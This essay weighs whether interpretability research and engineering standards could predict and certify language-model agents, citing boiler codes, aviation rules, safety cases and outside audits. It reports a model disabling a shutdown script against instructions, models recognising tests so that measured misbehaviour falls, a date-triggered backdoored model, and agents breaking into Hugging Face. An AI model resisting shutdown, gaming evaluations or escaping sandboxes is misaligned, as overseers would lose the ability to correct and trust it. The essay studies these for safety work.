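Companies increasingly use language models as agents, which carry out long tasks by running programs, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Each output becomes part of the next input. A theory that predicts each action correctly 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, would predict all of 1,000 actions correctly only about 37% of the time. It could do much worse, because a single unpredicted action may put the agent in a situation that the rest of the forecast did not allow for. In a system where small differences double at every step, an error of one part in a million grows to the size of the whole quantity in 20 steps.

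Some systems may be computationally irreducible, meaning that the fastest way to find out what they will do is to run them step by step. If agents are like this, the best way to learn how one will behave in a given environment is to put it there and watch. Even a perfect account of the network would leave out the websites, programs and people the agent interacts with.

However, an engineer rarely needs to know the exact sequence of actions. We can use past records to estimate how many wet days London will have next year without being able to predict which days they will be. Similarly, we might be able to predict how often an agent fails even when we can't predict its individual actions. Errors don't always grow either, since an agent that tests its own code can recover from many different mistakes and reach the same result.

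Some limits on behaviour also hold over a long chain of steps. Suppose the chance of a forbidden action at each step is at most one in a million, whatever has happened before. Then the chance of at least one forbidden action in 1,000 steps is at most one in a thousand, because the probability that any of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Limiting the risk over a long chain therefore only requires limiting it at each step. But the limit at each step has to hold for every web page, error message and earlier output that the agent could have in front of it. Ordinary testing can't establish that, so a theory would be especially valuable here, and also especially hard to get.

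A coarse explanation can sometimes predict what an agent will do without any account of its weights. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind describe an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through a list of maths problems on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down before the model had finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown.

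The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found a likely cause: the model could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown, and the instructions didn't make clear enough which took priority. They changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took absolute precedence, and the model then always complied. They had successfully predicted an agent's behaviour, but only in one environment, and their result doesn't show how often the model would resist a shutdown elsewhere.

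### Whether theory can keep up

*On Developing a Mathematical Theory of Interpretability*, a forum post from early 2023 or before, warns that finding the right statement of a theorem and proving it takes so long that engineers may change how they build networks in the meantime. Mathematicians would then always be adding rigour to observations other people had already made, often about designs nobody uses any more.

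Another reason the post gives to keep going is that mathematics often turns out to be useful in ways its creators did not plan. For example, physicists use the representation theory of Lie groups (roughly, the mathematics of continuous symmetry) to make predictions about fundamental forces, but pure mathematicians developed much of this theory while working on other questions. The post leaves open whether mathematics suits trained networks as well as it suits nature. It also describes the project as a bet on having plenty of time before AI becomes dangerous.

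Simon and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop, in reply to critics who object that decades of searching have produced no theory of deep learning. Engineers, for example, built steam engines before anyone had a theory of thermodynamics. Researchers also now have large, successful networks to measure, which earlier theorists lacked. Simon and colleagues list ten open problems, including predicting the exponents of scaling laws, and expect learning mechanics to be able to solve them within a decade. They accept that a full account of large language models will take a long time, but point out that theories of small pieces, such as rules for transferring learning rates, are already useful.

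Changes of architecture may also matter less than one would expect. Convolutional networks and transformers are very different designs, but they perform similarly as image classifiers when trained with the same amount of data and compute. Different networks often represent their inputs in similar ways, and the similarity tends to increase as models get larger and better, even between models of images and models of text. If this is because the networks all learn the same structure in the data, a theory of that structure would still apply when architectures change. However, Simon and colleagues cite recent work showing that the apparent convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

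The history of language models only partly supports the argument about speed. Researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and most language models still use it, so theoretical work on transformers begun soon afterwards would still be useful. The way people use the models has changed much more. Many models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and *A Pragmatic Vision* notes that standard interpretability methods often break on these models, partly because generating each token involves sampling at random from the model's probabilities. This suggests that theories of training are less likely to go out of date than theories of what a deployed model will do.

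AI may also speed up the research, and some people think theorists should leave the work to it. Simon and colleagues think people working with AI are more likely to make the breakthroughs. They add that people who want to oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand. But faster research would also help engineers, so it might not close the gap.

### The pragmatic vision

None of these arguments proves that a predictive theory is impossible, but they are all relevant to how much effort it deserves. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used to aim to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision* explains why the team has given this up in favour of whatever methods make progress on specific safety problems. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in 2025 for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reported Nanda's view that the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

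The team gives several practical reasons. Sparse autoencoders leave approximation errors that don't appear to be going away. When researchers switch off one component, others often take over its role, so the experiment doesn't clearly show what the component does. Networks that are legible by design cost too much to compete with the best models. The team was also unhappy with how it had measured its progress. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them largely by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations for a given number of active features, but nobody knew how accurate a reconstruction had to be to be useful.

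The team now recommends that researchers choose a task with a measurable result, try the simplest methods first, and develop complicated ones only when those fail. Its main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations that corresponded to this recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%.

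This is good evidence for the pragmatic approach, since it exposed a problem that the tests had hidden and required very little understanding of the model. It is weaker evidence about prediction, because the subtraction only partly removed the effect and editing a model's activations can have side effects. The true rate outside the tests could therefore be higher or lower than 8%.

Nanda's team does not rule out that full reverse-engineering could work. It would change its mind if an ambitious method did better than simple ones at a useful task, such as finding a hidden goal that other researchers have deliberately trained into a model, or predicting the smallest change to a prompt that will stop the model from behaving deceptively. A more accurate sparse autoencoder would not be enough. The team also wants research to produce useful results within about ten years, and gives special weight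 to the possibility that very powerful AI will arrive in two to five. Someone who expects a much longer wait could therefore accept all the team's evidence and still prefer the ambitious approach.

### The ambitious vision

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, defended the older goal a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, giving his own opinion rather than his team's. He compares interpretability to debugging. A programmer can print a few values, run the program and guess again, or use a debugger to inspect everything at once, which often reveals several wrong assumptions. Gao thinks full understanding would help most when two explanations of a model predict the same visible behaviour, as they might if the model were scheming against its developers.

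He also argues that understanding stays useful for longer. Researchers who know why a safety method works have a better idea of which changes to a model will break it, unlike someone who fixes software by switching settings until the fault disappears. This directly answers the argument about speed, but it holds only if the mechanisms carry over to later models.

As evidence of progress, Gao compares explanations of two behaviours that he considers about equally complex. In 2022, researchers explained how a model completes the sentence about Mary and John using a circuit of over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, for a total of more than 1,500 channels, and they did not try to explain the MLPs. The circuits in Gao's sparse models have about six channels and neurons. But his team trained those models to be easy to interpret, while the 2022 researchers studied an ordinary one.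 Drori's experiments also suggest that the search for circuits like Gao's can find ones the full model doesn't use.

Gao agrees with Nanda's team that the field needs measurable goals, but disagrees about which ones. One of his tests is to replace a network's activations with the values an explanation predicts and check whether the network still performs as well. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers have devised. He takes this as a sign that there is plenty of room for progress, though a sceptic could conclude that nobody has started to succeed.

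His next milestone would be an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018. He expects researchers would find recurring patterns in it that would make GPT-2 easier to explain. There would be much less reason to expect the approach to work on modern models if the strictest scores stayed at zero after several more years of work, or if a full explanation of GPT-1 did little to help explain GPT-2.

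A commenter on Gao's essay doubted that the goal makes sense, because no person could hold all the detail that a model has absorbed from the world. The same problem arises if the goal is only that a person could answer any single question about the model, given enough time. To be certain of even one answer, that person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the model that might change it, which again requires all the detail. If Gao would settle for answers that are more reliable than those from simpler methods, the commenter saw little difference between his vision and the pragmatic one. The commenter still wanted the research to continue, partly because it seems more likely to apply to future systems.

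### How far there is to go

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares support interpretability research but think it has barely begun. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they guess that the field has come between 1/50th and 1/5,000th of the way to understanding models well enough to deal with the most serious problems in AI.

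Yudkowsky compares language models with Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its engineers could have said exactly what every number in it meant and predicted with some confidence what would happen if they changed one. The best work of this kind on a language model that Yudkowsky had seen by the end of 2024 was a demonstration by Transluce, an independent research lab. A model with 8 billion weights had said that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. The researchers found strong activity in parts of the model associated with dates, the 9/11 attacks and Bible verses. As a date or a verse, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activity for dates and verses, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky applauded the work but noted that a similar fault in a five-line program would have been trivial to fix.

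Yudkowsky and Soares call their estimate a guess, and it isn't based on a defined unit of progress. If the field's achievements doubled every year, it would need about 6 years to make up a factor of 50 and about 12 to make up a factor of 5,000, assuming the target stayed the same. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the target to get further away, because each generation of models is much more complicated than the last. They also say that interpretability has received very little money compared with work on making AI more capable, so slow progress is partly a result of low investment. About a decade ago they advised a large foundation to spend a billion dollars on the field if it could find a way to, and they would still give that advice. It would count strongly against their estimate if researchers could state everything a number in part of a language model does and predict the effect of changing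 it, as Deep Blue's engineers could with their program.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was much more hopeful in April 2025. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he said Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet that within 5 to 10 years the field would have a dependable way to diagnose even very advanced models, like an MRI scan for AI. He was less sure this would be soon enough, because he thought AI systems as capable as a "country of geniuses" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. He acknowledged that although Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more.

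The date is now close, and the goal is hard to check because Amodei did not say how to count problems or what share would be "most". He described an experiment in which one team at Anthropic planted a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some of them using interpretability tools. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 went further, because nobody had planted the problem. But these individual successes don't show how many problems the same methods would miss.

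A larger version of the planted-fault experiment could measure that. If a team found 5 out of 5 planted faults, we could be 95% confident that it would find more than half of faults like these. For the same confidence that it would find more than 90%, it would need to find 29 out of 29. Comparing its results with those of a second team that had the same time and compute but could only run the model would show how much the interpretability tools had contributed. The usefulness of the result would still depend on whether the planted faults resembled those that training produces by accident.

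## Could engineering standards require evidence from inside a model?

Engineers can certify things that nobody can fully explain, such as the steel cable mentioned earlier. A standard needs a specification, repeatable tests, a safety margin and somebody with the authority to refuse a certificate. Steam boilers had all four before physicists could explain the strength of steel.

### The boiler code

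In the 1830s, boilers on American steamboats exploded so often that the US government paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to investigate. Its researchers tested popular explanations, such as the idea that water in an overheated boiler turned into explosive gas, and measured how the strength of boiler plate changed with temperature. An 1852 law required inspectors to test steamboat boilers above their working pressure. Factory boilers were regulated later. In 1905 one exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state soon adopted boiler rules, and in 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a code that other states could use.

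The code included a formula for the highest pressure at which a boiler could work:

P = (S × t × E)/(R × F)

Here S is the strength of the plate, t its thickness, E the strength of the riveted seam as a share of the plate's, R the boiler's inside radius, and F the factor of safety, which was 5. Suppose the plate is half an inch thick and breaks at 55,000 pounds per square inch, the seam is 80% as strong as the plate, and the radius is 30 inches. The shell should burst at about 733 pounds per square inch, so the code would allow a fifth of that, or 147. An inspector would also fill the boiler with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times the permitted level.

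The formula is partly theoretical, since it comes from balancing the forces on a cylinder, but engineers found S by pulling strips of plate until they broke. Until 1934, physicists had not proposed the modern explanation of why metals give way under far less stress than the bonds between their atoms should withstand. The code did not need this explanation because strips of similar plate broke at similar loads, and the factor of safety covered the differences.

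Despite this margin, some boilers cracked along their riveted seams at ordinary pressures, and chemists eventually traced the cracks to alkaline water that had concentrated there. A safety factor of five protects well against plate that is weaker than expected, but much less well against a cause of failure that nobody has considered.

### What carries over to a network

The specification and the tests carry over fairly well. Cybenko, Ackerman and Lintilhac (2024), in *TEL'M*, propose that testers of a language model define the task, the property of interest and a metric for it, then design an experiment and analyse the results. The tester also has to state the distribution of prompts. With 738 random prompts, a tester can place the true success rate within a range 10 percentage points wide, at 95% confidence. Networks have an advantage over boilers here, because every copy has the same weights,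 whereas a boiler may be made from a bad batch of steel.

The safety margin in a boiler test is hard to reproduce for a language model. Pressure is a single number, and a boiler that holds at 220 pounds per square inch will normally also hold at 147. Prompts have no such scale. The model that wrote secure code when the year was 2023 could have passed any number of tests with that date, and none would have shown how it behaved when the year was 2024. Unlike a boiler, a model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently did something like this.

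A developer could test many more prompts but would still have to guess which differences between them matter. Engineers who knew about the alkaline water could test for it and change the design. The equivalent for a network would be evidence about what inside it could change its behaviour.

### Hubinger's proposal

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who led the experiment with the two dates, had proposed a standard of this kind in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023). He thought behavioural tests were a reasonable way to measure what a model can do, because a model would have difficulty hiding its full ability at a task while being fine-tuned on it. He thought good intentions were much easier to fake, because a model that behaves well during training for the wrong reasons gets the same reward as one that behaves well for the right ones.

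He therefore worried that society would define safety as passing behavioural tests run by outside auditors. Catching a capable model that is trying to deceive its testers may be harder than training one that never becomes deceptive. If developers only had to pass the tests, they would have little reason to work on preventing deception.

Hubinger proposed instead that evaluators assess how well the developer understands what sort of model it has produced and why. Developers would need to show greater understanding for more capable models, and behavioural tests would continue alongside these assessments. He didn't insist on mechanistic interpretability, since an explanation of why the training process produces a safe model could also count.

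Hubinger could not say what the test would be. It had to work with any method of understanding a model, and be demanding enough to catch dangerous failures, but he knew of no model that anyone understood that well. He considered three existing techniques:

- **Causal scrubbing.** Researchers swap activations that an explanation treats as interchangeable, then check whether the model still performs as well. An explanation that simply declares the whole model relevant allows no swaps, so it passes without explaining anything.
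- **Auditing games.** Planted-fault experiments like Anthropic's measure how good the searching team's tools are, but not how well anybody understands the model up for release.
- **Predicting behaviour on new inputs.** A developer could do this by training a similar model and watching it. It is also unclear why success on inputs that testers can create would carry over to ones they can't. A model might misbehave only after seeing the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored, and testers could not show it those factors.

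In later comments, Hubinger offered some partial ideas. A developer might show that it can remove a fault just by taking examples out of the training data, which would show some knowledge of what the model learned from each one. A reader pointed out that nobody could afford to retrain a frontier model for this, and Hubinger agreed that it would need a cheaper approximation. He also suggested requiring developers to explain every failure after it happened, much as air accident investigators do. That could work if early failures are survivable and share causes with later ones.

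Another reader replied that Redwood Research, a nonprofit, was trying to repair causal scrubbing. Its version penalised large explanations and let an adversary look for parts of the model that an explanation had wrongly treated as unimportant. This addresses explanations that include everything, but Hubinger also worried about explanations that hold only on average over a narrow set of inputs. These are about as useful to evaluators as behavioural tests, because the failures evaluators fear most may occur on other inputs.

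### Drafting a clause with today's methods

A standard could start with one named behaviour instead of the whole model. Using methods that exist in 2026, a clause might read:

1. The developer names a harmful behaviour, states the inputs to which the limit applies, and identifies the internal signals that it thinks affect the behaviour.
2. Before the test, the developer forecasts how often the behaviour will occur on new inputs, both in the ordinary model and with each signal suppressed or strengthened.
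3. An independent assessor writes the inputs, makes the edits, and makes random edits of the same size for comparison.
4. The forecasts for the ordinary model must be more accurate than those of a team with equal time and compute that can run the model but not look inside it.
5. The limit applies to the highest rate found under any of the developer's edits that leave the model's general abilities intact.
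6. The developer repeats the procedure after any further training.

The fifth provision adds a kind of safety margin. Under it, an assessor would have judged Claude Sonnet 4.5 by the 8% from Anthropic's edited runs rather than the 0% from its ordinary tests.

This clause would still fail in several ways. A developer could make all the edits privately, record the results and submit them as forecasts. This would show careful measurement but no understanding of why the edits work. The comparison in the fourth provision prevents this only for the ordinary model, and only if the assessor's inputs differ enough from the developer's.

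Edits may also miss their target. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that when Anthropic tried to suppress that model's awareness of tests, the model mentioned being tested less often, but its unspoken awareness apparently changed little. The rate after an edit could therefore be too low. It could instead be too high if the edit disables a safeguard that would work in real use. Suppressing the awareness modestly increased the model's cooperation with harmful instructions, but Anthropic noted that suspecting a test might be part of how the model recognises misuse.

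A developer that has to satisfy the clause may also train the model until the signal disappears. The model might stop using the information or represent it where the assessor isn't looking. And the clause covers only behaviours that somebody thought to name. The clause seems useful as a stress test, but it doesn't provide the worst-case assurance that Hubinger wanted.

### What the rules require now

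Aviation regulators already demand evidence from inside ordinary software. Under DO-178C, the main standard for software on aircraft, developers have to trace code to the requirements it serves. For the most critical software, they also have to show that tests written from those requirements run every part of the code. They must explain or remove any code that these tests don't run, because it might do something nobody asked for.

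This test loses its value for a neural network. The program that runs a network is a short loop of multiplications, and almost any input exercises all of it. The weights determine what the network does, but nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement.

Aviation bodies have therefore looked for other evidence. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance for machine-learned components that assist people or work alongside them. Applicants define the conditions in which a component will operate, show that the data cover those conditions, and provide evidence that its performance will generalise and remain stable. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been drafting a similar standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for components whose weights stay fixed after training.

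EASA's guidance comes closest to requiring evidence about mechanisms, because it has objectives for explainability, by which EASA means giving people understandable and relevant information about how an application produces its results. But the applicant chooses the method. A runway detector that highlights the part of the image it relied on might give a pilot enough explanation without showing how the network would respond to an unfamiliar runway.

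ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), an international standard on the robustness of neural networks, covers formal methods, which can produce evidence from a network's weights without requiring anyone to understand how the network works. For example, an engineer can prove that no change below a certain size to any pixel in an image will alter the network's answer. A program calculates this from the weights without having to identify any features or circuits. The guarantee covers only small changes to the inputs the engineer chose.

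The rules for general-purpose models are broader and leave more to the developer. The European Union published a voluntary code of practice for these models in July 2025. Companies that sign it agree to evaluate their most capable models with state-of-the-art methods, which may include red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures) and simulations. They also agree to leave a safety margin and to explain in writing why the remaining risk is acceptable. Interpretability findings could support that explanation, but the code doesn't require them.

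California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but it lets the developers choose the tests. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the California act and the EU's AI Act, and draws on ISO 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI. A company can meet ISO 42001 by having good procedures, regardless of what it knows about the inside of its models.

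A law can also require an independent audit without requiring anyone to examine the model's internals. New York City's rules for automated hiring tools, enforced since 2023, require a yearly bias audit. The auditor compares how often the tool selects or favourably scores people of different sexes and races. None of the rules described here appears to require an explanation of the mechanism behind a model's behaviour.

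### Internal evidence in Anthropic's release decisions

Some developers now collect such evidence voluntarily. With each major model, Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on the model's abilities and safety tests. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic tried using attribution graphs, sparse autoencoder features and other interpretability methods to investigate the model's behaviour.

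One new tool translated activations into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works:

1. Make two copies of the model under study.
2. Give the first copy an activation, and have it write a description.
3. Give only the description to the second copy, and have it try to rebuild the activation.
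4. Train both copies to make the rebuilt activation closer to the original.

Before Anthropic released Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. They also found that AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model did better with the tool than without it.

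By spring, the cards regularly included work of this kind. The cards for Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 both have a section in which Anthropic searches the model's activations for signs of deception or awareness of being tested.

The November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports such evidence as a score. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript of an automated audit. A judge then rates the transcript from 1 to 10 on whether the model internally treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means the evidence connects this awareness to something the model chose to do. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

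cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. To see why this matters, suppose that a model misbehaves in 1% of all transcripts, and only in the 57% where awareness of the test had no clear effect. If it would misbehave equally often in the other 43% without that awareness, the real rate would be about 1.75%. But the scenarios that look most like tests may also be the most tempting ones, in which case the real rate could be much higher. Without an estimate of the effect, nobody can convert the 43% into a margin.

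The most important change in Anthropic's assessments in 2026 came from observing how models behaved. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after its models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, kept the rating at "low".

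It is also unclear what internal finding would have stopped a release. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then uses judgement to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, without saying what result would have been too high. He thinks most of the decisions are good. But an outside certifier would need to know the limit in advance, as a boiler inspector did.

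### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to industries such as aerospace and nuclear power, and examines recent attempts to adapt it to advanced AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers use safety cases to explain why a model is safe enough to develop or deploy.

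A safety case divides a main claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. A developer might argue that a model will not sabotage its work because it lacks the ability, because monitors would catch it, or because it has no tendency to try. Interpretability could support the last of these. Anthropic published three sketches of such arguments in 2024, one based on mechanistic interpretability. Anthropic thought a mathematical guarantee of safety in the real world was probably infeasible, but that a safety case should ideally put a limit on the probability of a catastrophe.

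This format suits internal evidence better than a pass mark does, because a reader can see which claim depends on the evidence and what would be left without it. If a probe for deception proved unreliable, the developer would have to withdraw the claim that relied on it or find other support for that claim.

OpenAI moved towards this approach after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful actions). OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

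The guidelines cover training and not the later use of models. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes their main recommendations, which include:

- reviewing training data so that models don't get rewarded for cheating
- attacking the company's own sandboxes to find ways out before a model does
- storing records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter
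- tracking whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that block further progress

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, adds that several senior managers would review each safety case and any one of them could veto the training run. If nobody responds to a serious alert in time, the run should stop automatically.

The threshold for recognising tests is the closest of these to the clause drafted above. A developer could measure this recognition from the model's activations, as Anthropic does, or count how often the model mentions being tested. The choice matters because some of Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested never appeared in what it wrote.

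OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to its next stage. Much of the evidence concerns monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Monitorability is easier to test than understanding, because researchers can provoke known kinds of misbehaviour and count how often the monitor catches them. But the written reasoning is itself model output, and it can leave out what matters.

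On 1 December, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, described an OpenAI proposal for shared standards for all developers. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before a model crossed a set capability level, and the criteria for the first level would focus on monitorability. The proposal resembles Hubinger's plan to tie safety requirements to capability, but it focuses on monitorability instead of understanding.

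OpenAI would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The boiler code worked partly because a pound per square inch was the same in every factory, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

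### Who would check the evidence

Certifiers can use evidence from inside a model only if they can examine it. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, partly to meet its commitments under the voluntary White House Accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors may see training data, source code and versions of a model saved during training, depending on their task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's own tests.

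Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research will assess four claims that could form the outline of a safety case. The claims are that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but it can't report what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

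Goodfire has the job closest to interpretability. Its researchers will analyse the internals of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own staff improve them. This is closer to consulting than to certification, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can choose which employees some of the assessors speak to, and that the assessors get less than the "employee-like" access its chief executive promised in September. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack also had only six days on site, and delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Checking a claim about a model's internals could take longer, because the assessor would have to repeat the interventions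 and look for explanations that the developer had missed. The published terms also do not appear to let any of the four assessors block a release, whereas a boiler inspector could refuse a certificate.

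## Could engineers set a performance target and build a network to meet it?

An engineer could use the boiler code to work backwards from a customer's order. For a boiler like the one described earlier, but working at 200 pounds per square inch, the formula gives a plate thickness of about 0.68 inches. An inspector then uses a water test to check whether the finished boiler holds. To do the same with a network, engineers would have to state a performance target, design the training to meet it, and verify that the finished network does. They can do all three for some small networks with simple tasks, but not yet for a large language model.

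### Stating the target

A target for a network can take the form

Pr[the network fails on x] ≤ p, for x drawn at random from D,

where D is a distribution of inputs. The engineer has to define failure, describe D and choose p. Cybenko and colleagues define the properties of language models in much the same way. For example, a model might count as correct if it gives the right answer to at least 95% of random prompts from D.

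Failure is easy to define in a board game. It can mean losing to a given opponent, which a few lines of code can detect. Noughts and crosses has only 5,478 positions that can arise in play, so a program could check a network's move in every one. Wu and colleagues also mention formal mathematics and simulated physical environments as cases where people can specify both the inputs and the loss exactly.

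Even an exact definition of failure may be impossible to check. *Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a statement specification, which describes what a task should accomplish, from a solution specification, which describes how to verify the result. The task "solve x³ − x = 0" has both, since anyone can check an answer by substituting it into the equation. In chess, turning a won position into a draw or a loss is a precisely defined mistake, but in most positions nobody can prove which side is winning.

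Many tasks for language models lack both specifications. Helpful advice depends on what the user wants and already knows, and two careful graders may disagree about it. Honesty is even harder to specify, because a false statement isn't a lie if the speaker believes it. To judge whether a model was honest, an engineer would need to compare its answer with what it represents internally, so interpretability might be necessary just to define the target.

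Engineers can replace a vague requirement with rules that a program can check. A Chevrolet dealer's chatbot once agreed to sell a customer a car for $1, and Stoica and colleagues suggest requiring every offer to be above a minimum price. That rule would have blocked the $1 offer, but a chatbot could obey it and still give bad advice about which car to buy.

Choosing the distribution D is a separate problem. Cybenko and colleagues note that D could be explicit, such as all strings of 100 binary digits with equal probability, or a record of real use, such as the prompts people gave ChatGPT in 2023. But future inputs can differ from past records because people bring new tasks to models as the models improve, attackers search for prompts that cause failures, and an agent's later inputs depend on its earlier actions. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a research agenda from the US military's advanced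 research agency and its partners, concludes that today's static benchmarks do not credibly predict how agents will perform in the real world.

### How many tests a target needs

Suppose the engineer has settled all this and wants to verify the target by testing. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim a rate below p at 95% confidence, the engineer needs this chance to be at most 5%:

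(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7/p:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| Fewer than 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million |
| Fewer than 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion |

A network that only just meets the target, with a true failure rate of exactly p, has only a 5% chance of getting through 3/p tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is a tenth of p, the chance is 74%. Developers would therefore have to aim for a failure rate well below the target or run many more tests.

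In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered an aircraft system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Such a system fails on average once in about 10 billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would expect to wait over a million years for the first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

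Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could save time by fixing faults as they found them and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as researchers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 bugs had been removed, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. They concluded that engineers would have to accept lower requirements or give up measuring reliability by experiment.

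Littlewood similarly argues in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can scientifically justify are relatively modest. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends probabilistic testing. But *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the standard also describes ultra-high reliability as very difficult to demonstrate this way.

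Engineers can run tests faster on language models than on flight software. A flight control program receives at least ten inputs a second, so a ten-hour flight contains at least 360,000 chances to fail, and engineers usually can't run the tests much faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. A company can also run many copies of a language model at once. A service that answers a billion prompts a day would reach 3 billion tests in three days.

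Deciding which answers are failures could take much longer. If an automatic grader wrongly flags one good answer in 100,000, 3 billion good answers will produce 30,000 false alarms for people to review. If the grader misses half of the real failures, the engineer needs twice as many tests. For a one-in-a-billion target, the grader's errors would have to be extremely rare or very well understood.

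### What internal knowledge would have to add

One way to avoid so many tests is to use the system's structure. Butler and Finelli examined a popular version, in which three teams write separate programs for the same task and the system uses the majority answer. The system fails only if at least two programs are wrong on the same input. If each program is wrong with probability p = 10⁻⁶ and their errors are independent, the probability of this is about 3p² = 3 × 10⁻¹², far too low for testers to measure directly.

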